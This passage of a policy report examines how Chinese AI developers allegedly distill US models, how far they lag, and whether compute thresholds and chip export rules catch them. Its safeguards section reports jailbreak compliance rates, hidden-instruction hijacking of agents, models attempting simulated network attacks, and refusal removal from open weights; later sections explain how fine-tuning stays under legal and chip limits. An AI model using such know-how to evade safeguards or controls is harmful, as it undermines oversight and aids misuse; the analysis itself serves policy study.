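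CNAS infers the value of distillation from the companies' behaviour. It argues that skilled firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if the campaigns were not worthwhile. It adds that China has a less developed industry for selling expert-written data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which may leave developers more dependent on answers from American models. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies must break free from "their reliance on shortcuts".

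Judging by behaviour, the campaigns were probably worth their price, but the price was low. Even 400 billion tokens would cost $2 million to $16 million at the list prices used earlier for Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and SecureWorld reports that resellers charge a fraction of official prices. A fairly small improvement could justify the purchase for a company that spends far more on chips.

Comparing test results does not settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to US ones on programming and science than on abstract puzzles. CNAS says we would expect this pattern if Chinese companies had copied the skills that are easiest to extract, but equally if they had put their limited resources into useful skills.

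China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral method used by developers everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. Chen and Li, writing in the state-run Global Times, add that the agencies provided no evidence. Their claim ignores the advisory's details about models, periods and methods, though outsiders cannot verify many of them.

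The ministry calls the charges groundless, which implies that the companies did not do what the agencies describe, but it also calls the practice normal, which suggests that they may well have done it and see nothing wrong with it. Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At the July talks in Chengdu, according to the US official, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

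The ministry's charge of a double standard is partly justified. In July it said that many US companies had used Chinese models for distillation. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. But using an open-weight model within its licence breaks no agreement, while the Chinese companies allegedly used false accounts to reach closed models. Elon Musk's courtroom answer about xAI and OpenAI is a closer parallel because it concerned a US company and a closed model.

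The most direct evidence of how much distillation matters would come from a company that lost access to the models it was distilling. Something like this may have happened to Z.AI in late 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If so, the outputs of US models mattered enough to affect a major Chinese developer's release schedule. However, the claim rests on one anonymous source, and a delay does not show how good the model would be without those outputs.

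The same person expected new US limits on computing power to push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot, which the agencies accuse of distilling 18 US models, usually goes six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter expect that gap to grow to a year or more if the company loses its overseas computing power. Its release schedule evidently still depends on chips, regardless of how many answers it has copied.

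## How far behind the followers are, and how safe their models are

A follower's lag behind the best models reflects everything it does to keep up, not just copying. The lag also determines how long others have to prepare before an ability becomes available with fewer restrictions. Researchers usually give the lag in months, and the figure depends heavily on which tests they choose.

### Turning test scores into months

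One method measures the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score on a test and an open-weight model doing the same. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, applies this method to 17 tests, with score thresholds usually five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

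This gap is backward-looking, meaning it measures the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. It has to be forecast, and it is longer if the frontier has recently sped up.

To combine many tests, researchers borrow item response theory from human exams. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses its simplest form. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

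p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(δ − θ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. A program finds the values that best fit all the results at once, which puts every model on one scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) works in a similar way.

On that index, US developers have made every frontier model since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, in data through December 2025. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI put the average gap at three months in October 2025 and at four months, or 8 index points, for January to May 2026. The Chinese and open-weight figures cover different periods and overlapping groups of models, so the difference between them has no clear meaning.

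Converting points into months is also imprecise. Epoch AI found that the frontier had gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months, not four. The frontier may have moved faster in 2026, or a few large jumps may have distorted the averages.

### Different tests, different gaps

The LessWrong analysis found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 and have grown since. Models are probably further behind on private tests because some developers train on public test questions or tune their models to the kind of question they expect.

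Some of the gap on private tests may not reflect a real difference in ability. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have helped its models.

Estimates for individual models differ just as much. Two bloggers have calculated gaps on a popular index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) covers GLM-5.2, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) covers Kimi K3. The best source on hacking skills is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

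| Model and release | Tests | Months behind | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own selection | about 2 | CAISI |
| | CAISI's tests | about 8 | CAISI |
| | short hacking tasks | 5 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| | short hacking tasks | 4 | AISI |
| | simulated network attacks | almost 7 | AISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
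| | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |

The boldest claims were about Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages and cost 40 per cent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3 solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some US models scored close to 90 per cent.

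The Artificial Analysis index favours K3 because 58 per cent of it is agents' tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong. On the ECI, scaling01 gave K3 a preliminary score of 155.5, with a 90 per cent interval more than four points wide. At 14 points a year, that width equals nearly four months of progress, so the uncertainty in K3's score is almost as large as the gap. The same article predicts that Chinese models will need 11 months to match Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

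Private tests do not always show a wider gap. K3 came second on a private test of long office tasks run by Artificial Analysis (2026), which suggests that the gap depends on the kind of work as well as on whether the questions are secret.

Performance gaps are harder to interpret in percentages than in months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between US and Chinese models at 6 per cent in June, and the state-run newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. A percentage gap shrinks as the leading models approach perfect test scores, even if the followers remain just as many months behind.

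Later estimates in months do not show the gap closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October 2026, six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills, and open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

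### US government tests of Chinese models

Since September 2025, CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese open-weight models, all of which trailed the leading US models. The table below gives scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, has models rewrite a program in another programming language. CTF-Archive consists of hacking puzzles, and ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

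| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-style mathematics | 97.1 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 32 | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | – | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

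The mathematics test cannot show much of a gap because every model is near the maximum. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on the private one. The hacking tests are public and still show large gaps, so private questions don't fully explain why the followers trail. The followers seem weakest at long tasks with many steps.

Developers rated their own models more favourably than CAISI did. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and that its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

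On DeepSeek's published scores, V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier, but CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months. CAISI rated V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 400 points on its scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

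CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the scores. Its British counterpart, AISI, also found that the Chinese models trailed. AISI put the gap in hacking skills at six to ten months for models released during most of 2025, and found that it later narrowed to four to seven months.

In the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so these results show a danger to small, poorly protected organisations more than to well-guarded ones.

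### A student that beat its alleged teacher

A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models built by unauthorised distillation do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) offers a counterexample in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. He tested models on ten security flaws that his team had found and never published, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. Z.AI's GLM 5.1 found and exploited more of them than Opus 4.6, the model it had allegedly copied. A small Qwen model, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, also beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios.

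Using unpublished flaws strengthens this test, because GLM 5.1 could not have memorised them. But the test has only ten scenarios, and the government evaluations suggest a smaller advantage, if any. CAISI and AISI found GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM 5.1, only about level with Opus 4.6 on most hacking tasks, and AISI found it weaker on simulated network attacks. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also beat GLM 5.1 in Lebovic's own test.

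A student model can plausibly overtake its teacher in one field, since its developer can continue training it with reinforcement learning after the copying ends. A policy that assumes every copy is worse than the original would then underestimate some copies. A follower's model can also be dangerous while well behind. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

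### How fast prices fall anyway

Abilities also spread because they get cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the price falls by more than three-quarters during a seven-month lag.

Estimates of how fast the price of running a model falls vary widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold on a set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME. These estimates do not measure how fast the cost of training a model falls.

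Falling prices don't show what would happen if nobody copied, because distillation contributes to the decline. Companies make many of their cheap models by distilling their own larger ones, and a rule against imitation wouldn't stop that. Better algorithms and chips would lower prices in any case.

CAISI's cost comparison suggests that imitation may make little difference. The US model closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro in ability and price was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, costing between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini. A buyer could therefore get roughly the same ability at a similar price from a US company.

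Chinese models look far cheaper than large US ones. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for V4 Pro. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

Running a model of a given ability also takes less hardware over time. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that ran on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Stopping imitation might lengthen that delay, but a given ability would still become cheap and widely available.

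### Whether copies keep the teacher's safeguards

The provider of a closed model trains it to refuse certain requests and also runs filters and monitors around it. An imitator can copy the refusals if it collects them and keeps them in its training data, but not the filters, because they are separate programs and not part of the model's answers.

Tests have found weaker safeguards in Chinese open-weight models, though the weakness is uneven. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), compared with 8 per cent for the US models it tested.

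GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's July 2026 report. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but none of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks without an obviously malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models but less often than the other Chinese models. Publicly known methods of hijacking an agent, which hide instructions in emails or documents, never worked on it.

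Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests, and AISI found that safeguards rarely hindered the other open-weight models either.

Part of the difference comes from how the companies release their models. For the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the US models with their providers' filters on and the Chinese models without any, as if a user were running them privately. This fairly compares what a misuser would face, but it does not isolate what each model learned in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals, whether or not its developer copied another model.

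The developer's choices probably explain much of the rest. The US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI of copying Claude, yet CAISI found clear differences between their models' safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that imitation could teach a model to avoid toxic replies. But a developer that copies only coding and reasoning gets few examples of refusal, so it has to add its own safety training. None of these evaluations separated the effects of copying from those of the developer's own safety training.

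### Why a steady gap does not measure imitation

Chinese developers have stayed within several months of the frontier, but imitation is only one possible reason. Suppose a model's ability depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor r each year, and the follower always has 1/k as much, then

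lag in years = log k ÷ log r

With invented values of r = 20 and k = 10, the lag stays constant at about nine months. If copying makes the follower's compute go three times as far, k falls to 3.3 and the lag stays constant at about five months. But a follower that copies nothing and has 30 per cent of the leader's compute also trails by about five months, so it is impossible to tell from the lag alone whether a follower is copying.

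Epoch AI suspects that the capability gap has held steady because the compute gap has too, although it calls this a weak guess. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. CNAS notes that Chinese developers can partly offset this kind of deficit by smuggling chips or using foreign hardware remotely. Anthropic says they have stayed close because of loopholes in export controls as well as distillation.

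Developers also copy one another's methods without training on the outputs of one another's models. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some with several times less training compute.

Changes in the pace of improvement are ambiguous too. In an article, scaling01 found that Chinese developers had improved faster than US ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, and considered whether large-scale distillation had begun then. The article also lists other explanations, including that catching up is easier than leading and that the index's tests suit reinforcement learning.

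US release decisions also affect the measured gap. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If US companies hold their best models back for longer, Chinese developers will appear to be catching up even if their own progress has not changed.

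## What compute thresholds and chip controls still catch

An imitator may avoid compute-based controls because its model took too little compute to trigger a legal duty, or because it needs too few chips for export limits to hinder it. Whether it avoids either control depends on exactly what the rules count.

### What each law counts

The EU applies two compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, normally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The act requires the provider of such a model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the act itself presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic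 risk, which brings stricter duties.

The guidelines also explain how to add up the operations for the higher threshold. Developers count pre-training, all later training, and the computing used to generate synthetic data (training material written by a model), unless that data is public. A developer that samples 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the computing for all 100. A developer that starts from someone else's weights must also count the computing that produced them, but no developer has to count the computing that trained the teacher model that wrote its synthetic data.

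California and New York both set their training compute thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. *California SB 53* (2025) calls for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" and uses the threshold to decide which developers it covers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the total includes the initial training and any later fine-tuning or modification. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a similar definition that also lists reinforcement learning.

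| Computing used for | EU AI Act, 10²⁵ test | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| the student's pre-training | counts | counts |
| fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | counts | counts |
| running the teacher to write private training data | counts | not mentioned |
| running the teacher to write public training data | does not count | not mentioned |
| training the teacher | does not count | not mentioned |

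The EU's rule on synthetic data makes little difference to an imitator. Suppose the teacher uses a trillion parameters for each token. Generating a token then takes about 2 trillion FLOP, so the 4 billion tokens in the earlier example take 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 32-billion-parameter student took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including its base model, so generating the teacher's answers adds only about 0.2 per cent. To push this student over 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer would have to buy and train on about 3 trillion tokens, which would cost around $120 million at the standard price of Claude Fable 5.2.

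The rule is also hard to apply. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 per cent, but a developer that uses a teacher model through an API does not know how large that model is. And a developer that trains on a public dataset, such as the 1.2 million traces from OpenThoughts, does not count any of the compute used to generate it.

### The distillation clause that New York dropped

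New York's legislature anticipated imitation in a bill it passed in June 2025. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the bill defined a frontier model as either one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute to train, or one made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation broadly enough to include training on a larger model's output, so training on answers bought through an API would have qualified.

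Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a law firm's summary from January, still listed the distillation clause. But Hochul had negotiated an amendment with lawmakers, which she signed on 27 March 2026. It replaced the whole article with one that has no distillation clause. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the new version brings several definitions into line with California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

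The lost clause would have had large gaps anyway. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student costs about $2,200 in compute, while training its base model costs about $9.9 million, so a developer that downloaded the base model would probably have stayed below $5 million. The clause also covered only direct students of a model above 10²⁶, so a second developer could have distilled from the first student without falling under it. CNAS warned about this kind of chain. The student also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to its teacher, and a court would have had to decide whether a model meets that test if it nearly matches its teacher in mathematics but answers far fewer factual questions correctly.

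### Where the 32-billion-parameter student falls

The next table assumes that one company trained both the base model and the student and offers the student in all three places.

| Threshold | Student's compute | Duties the company escapes |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²³ | 35 times the threshold | none |
| EU, 10²⁵ | 35 per cent of it | notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing systemic risks, protecting the model against cyberattack, reporting serious incidents |
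| California, 10²⁶ | 3.5 per cent of it | publishing a transparency report, reporting safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, 10²⁶ | 3.5 per cent of it | publishing a transparency report, reporting safety incidents within 72 hours |

A company with annual revenue above $500 million would also escape the main requirement of both state laws, which is to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

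A developer that downloads the base model escapes more of the rules. The Commission generally treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original training. For this student, a third is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 4 billion tokens takes about a 1,500th of that, and even 400 billion tokens would take only a fifteenth. The teacher's computing doesn't count here, because for models below the systemic-risk threshold the Commission counts only the computing that directly changes the weights.

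New York defines a frontier developer by how much computing power the person "has used, or intends to use" to train the model, so someone who only fine-tunes another company's model probably falls outside that definition too.

With the same 18 trillion tokens of pre-training, a model would need about 93 billion parameters to cross the EU's higher threshold and about 930 billion to cross the American ones. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as DeepSeek-R1, only the parameters used count. Epoch AI estimates that training R1, which set off the alarm about cheap Chinese reasoning models in January 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below all but the lowest of these thresholds.

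Imitators that aim for broad, near-frontier ability can still cross some compute thresholds. If copying lets a developer match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using a third of the compute, the developer still needs 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the American thresholds but well above the EU's. The EU's systemic-risk duties apply even if the developer makes the weights public, and they also apply to developers outside Europe that offer the model there.

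The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of high-impact models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This could catch a very capable student. But the act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to rise over time. A student that matches last year's frontier might not qualify, even if it has the same dangerous abilities that caused concern then.

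The EU's rules also have stronger enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The duties for general-purpose models already apply, although the EU amended the act in 2026 and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline since updated.

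The American laws require much less, even of the developers they cover. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. In New York, a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has to publish little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The fines for breaking the reporting rules, up to $1 million for a first violation, apply only to larger developers.

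### Leading models below the threshold

The American thresholds may also miss models that are not imitations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high.

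*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as saying that many of the models used "considerably less", and reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user replies that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶.

If any of Anthropic's models crossed the compute threshold in both state laws, Anthropic is a frontier developer under those laws and needs a safety framework. But New York's law requires a transparency report only for models that are themselves above the threshold. Anthropic could release a model just below it, with abilities at or near the frontier, and have no legal duty to publish a report. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of these models.

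Kaplan's figures also show another flaw in the distillation clause. It covered only models distilled from ones trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would never have applied to anyone who copied one of the smaller Claude models.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If that continues, developers will need fewer and fewer operations to reach a given ability, and a fixed threshold will miss more of the models that have it. A training run of nearly 10²⁶ operations is still hard to hide, because it takes tens of millions of chip-hours on H100s. backslashN therefore goes further than the evidence in concluding that plans for international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters may already be failing. But the monitors would have to look for smaller runs than they had planned.

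Kaplan was replying to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies measure progress by pre-training loss instead. Each company would commit not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This limit would capture better algorithms, which lower the loss, but would miss most imitation. Companies measure pre-training loss on the base model, before fine-tuning, so a student model that gained 40 points in mathematics by copying reasoning traces would look no more advanced than its base model.

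### The chip rules of 2026

Chip controls apply regardless of how a developer trains its model. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence, and in 2026 it closed two routes by which Chinese companies could use advanced chips outside China.

One route around the controls was to buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirms that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself is located. The requirement dates from November 2023. Exporters had become unsure whether it still applied after BIS moved it into the broader AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, then announced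 in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had, until further notice.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in data centres abroad, in Malaysia for example, without importing any. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes how BIS restricted this in November. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the same embargoed countries or Macau. The requirement also applies when a data centre switches its existing chips to serving such customers.

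"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), in one data centre or across several linked to work as one. TPP multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

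BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to five countries where it sees a risk of diversion to China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

The parts of the rule have different dates:

- The limit on remote access and the requirements for the five countries took effect on 19 November 2026.
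- Some shipments already on their way had a further 30 days, until 19 December.
- Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".
- BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access deals "contestable", so data centres may challenge parts of the rule. The firm advises companies affected by the rule, so it has a reason to look for weak points.

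The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exporting certain AI model weights. That control would not have stopped imitation, because an imitator never handles the original model's weights. But its repeal shows that the US government is relying more on controlling chips than on controlling models.

### What an imitator can do with 750 chips

A limit of 750 chips restricts some kinds of work far more than others. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier cost estimates, with H100s running at 38 per cent of their top speed.

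| Task | Chip-hours | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student once on 4 billion tokens | 560 | 45 minutes |
| A set of trials like Olmo 3's | 37,000 | 2 days |
| Reinforcement learning like MiniMax-M1's | 258,000 | 2 weeks |
| Pre-training the student's base model | 2.5 million | 4½ months |
| A run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.3 million | 13 months |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 73 million | 11 years |

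The compute threshold hardly affects copying. A company could collect a teacher model's answers, try several training recipes and add a round of reinforcement learning without any data centre crossing it. MiniMax used only 512 chips for its reinforcement learning run, although frontier runs have grown a great deal since. But staying under the threshold makes pre-training a base model slow, and makes training anything close to a frontier model on rented chips impractical.

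A company could rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. This would help with separate experiments and with the many independent attempts that reinforcement learning needs, but much less with pre-training, in which the chips constantly exchange results. The rule also depends on suppliers and data centres knowing who their customers are. Resellers with thousands of fake accounts have already hidden imitators from AI providers, and shell companies could hide chip renters in the same way.

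### How efficiency helps both sides

Imitation is one of several ways to get more ability from the same chips. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that such gains have two effects at once. Through the "access effect", more developers can afford to reach a given ability as its cost falls. Through the "performance effect", each developer can reach a higher ability with the money it already spends.

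Suppose an ability costs $100 million to train, and better methods then make training ten times as efficient. The cost falls to $10 million, which many more companies can afford. But a company that still spends $100 million gets a model that would previously have cost $1 billion. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and the rest of the world has some time before those abilities spread.

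This argument supports thresholds and chip controls for a limited purpose. Governments can use them to identify the developers likely to reach a new ability first, and then require tests and information from those developers. They cannot keep the ability scarce permanently. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore want governments to prepare defences before the ability spreads, and to intervene in the spread of particularly dangerous abilities.

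Imitation fits only half of this account, because it gives followers most of the access effect but gives leaders little of the performance effect. A leader can distill its own model into cheaper versions, but it has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI points out that if a new method helps everyone equally, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power remains just as far behind. Only a method that helps followers more can close the gap, and distillation is the most convincing example Epoch AI found.

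Some methods favour the leading companies. Epoch AI notes that advances such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, save proportionally more computing in larger training runs. Leading companies can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their research. These advantages may offset part of what followers gain from imitation, though nobody has measured how much.

### Why a broad imitator still needs chips

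A company that wants to compete with frontier models in all areas cannot avoid large computing costs. It needs a strong base model, and although another developer may have published one, such releases may not continue. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Alibaba had shown signs of moving towards closed releases and that Meta was stepping back from its commitment to open models. If the best developers stop publishing their weights, an imitator will have to pay for its own pre-training.

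Reinforcement learning and experiments also need chips, and experiments take up most of the computing budget at AI companies. A developer that copies a teacher model's answers still doesn't learn which mixture of data, training order and settings will work. Even a developer that learned a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the rival would keep advancing in the meantime.

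Then the company has to serve its users. Answering takes about a third as much computing per token as training, so a model that has processed as many tokens for its users as it saw in pre-training has used another third of its pre-training compute. The 32-billion-parameter student saw 18 trillion tokens in pre-training. A service with a million users who each used 100,000 tokens a day would process that many in six months, and agents can use far more. Serving also uses chips less efficiently than training.

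Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, as saying the gap between US and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It is less sure about the longer run, because China may smuggle or rent chips or learn to make enough of its own. The November rule makes renting harder. The delays reported at Z.AI and Moonshot suggest access to chips already affects when Chinese companies can release new models.

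### When one dangerous skill is enough

These costs matter little to a person or group that wants a model for a single harmful purpose, because they have no customers to serve and no rivals to keep up with. They can download a base model, buy or collect answers on one subject, and ignore the teacher's other abilities.

Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens would take about three days on one ordinary server with eight H100s. That server has about 1 per cent of the TPP that counts as significant under the November rule. Fine-tuning on a smaller dataset like s1's would take less than an hour. Chip limits could not prevent such fine-tuning without also restricting ordinary businesses, and it would use too little compute to reach any training-compute threshold.

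An imitation model's abilities are limited. A weapon-related skill might depend on obscure facts and long, multi-step tasks, which are hard to copy. The frontier model may also refuse to answer the most useful questions, which leaves gaps in what the imitation can learn from it.

A malicious user might not need to copy a closed model, because anyone can download a strong open-weight model and remove its refusals. Imitation therefore adds to the danger only where a closed model can do something that no open-weight model can. Such gaps exist, but the government tests of hacking ability suggest that they last months rather than years.

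Chip controls can still affect this kind of user indirectly, through the supply of base models. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, and if chip limits slow them down, small groups will also wait longer for a stronger base to start from. That delay would stop helping once anyone else, including a US company, published an equally strong model.

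## Whether providers can stop their models from being copied

Chip limits and compute thresholds hardly affect a developer that only fine-tunes, so preventing imitation is mostly up to the companies that sell their models' answers. They can turn customers away, watch for suspicious use or change what the answers contain. CNAS credits existing defences with exposing the major copying campaigns, but takes the size of those campaigns as evidence that the defences are not enough.

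### Identity checks and regional bans

An identity check links an account to a real person or company, so the provider can refuse customers from banned regions and keep out anyone it has caught before. The Chinese campaigns got round Anthropic's regional ban, and the company has since strengthened verification on the routes that fraudulent accounts used most, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

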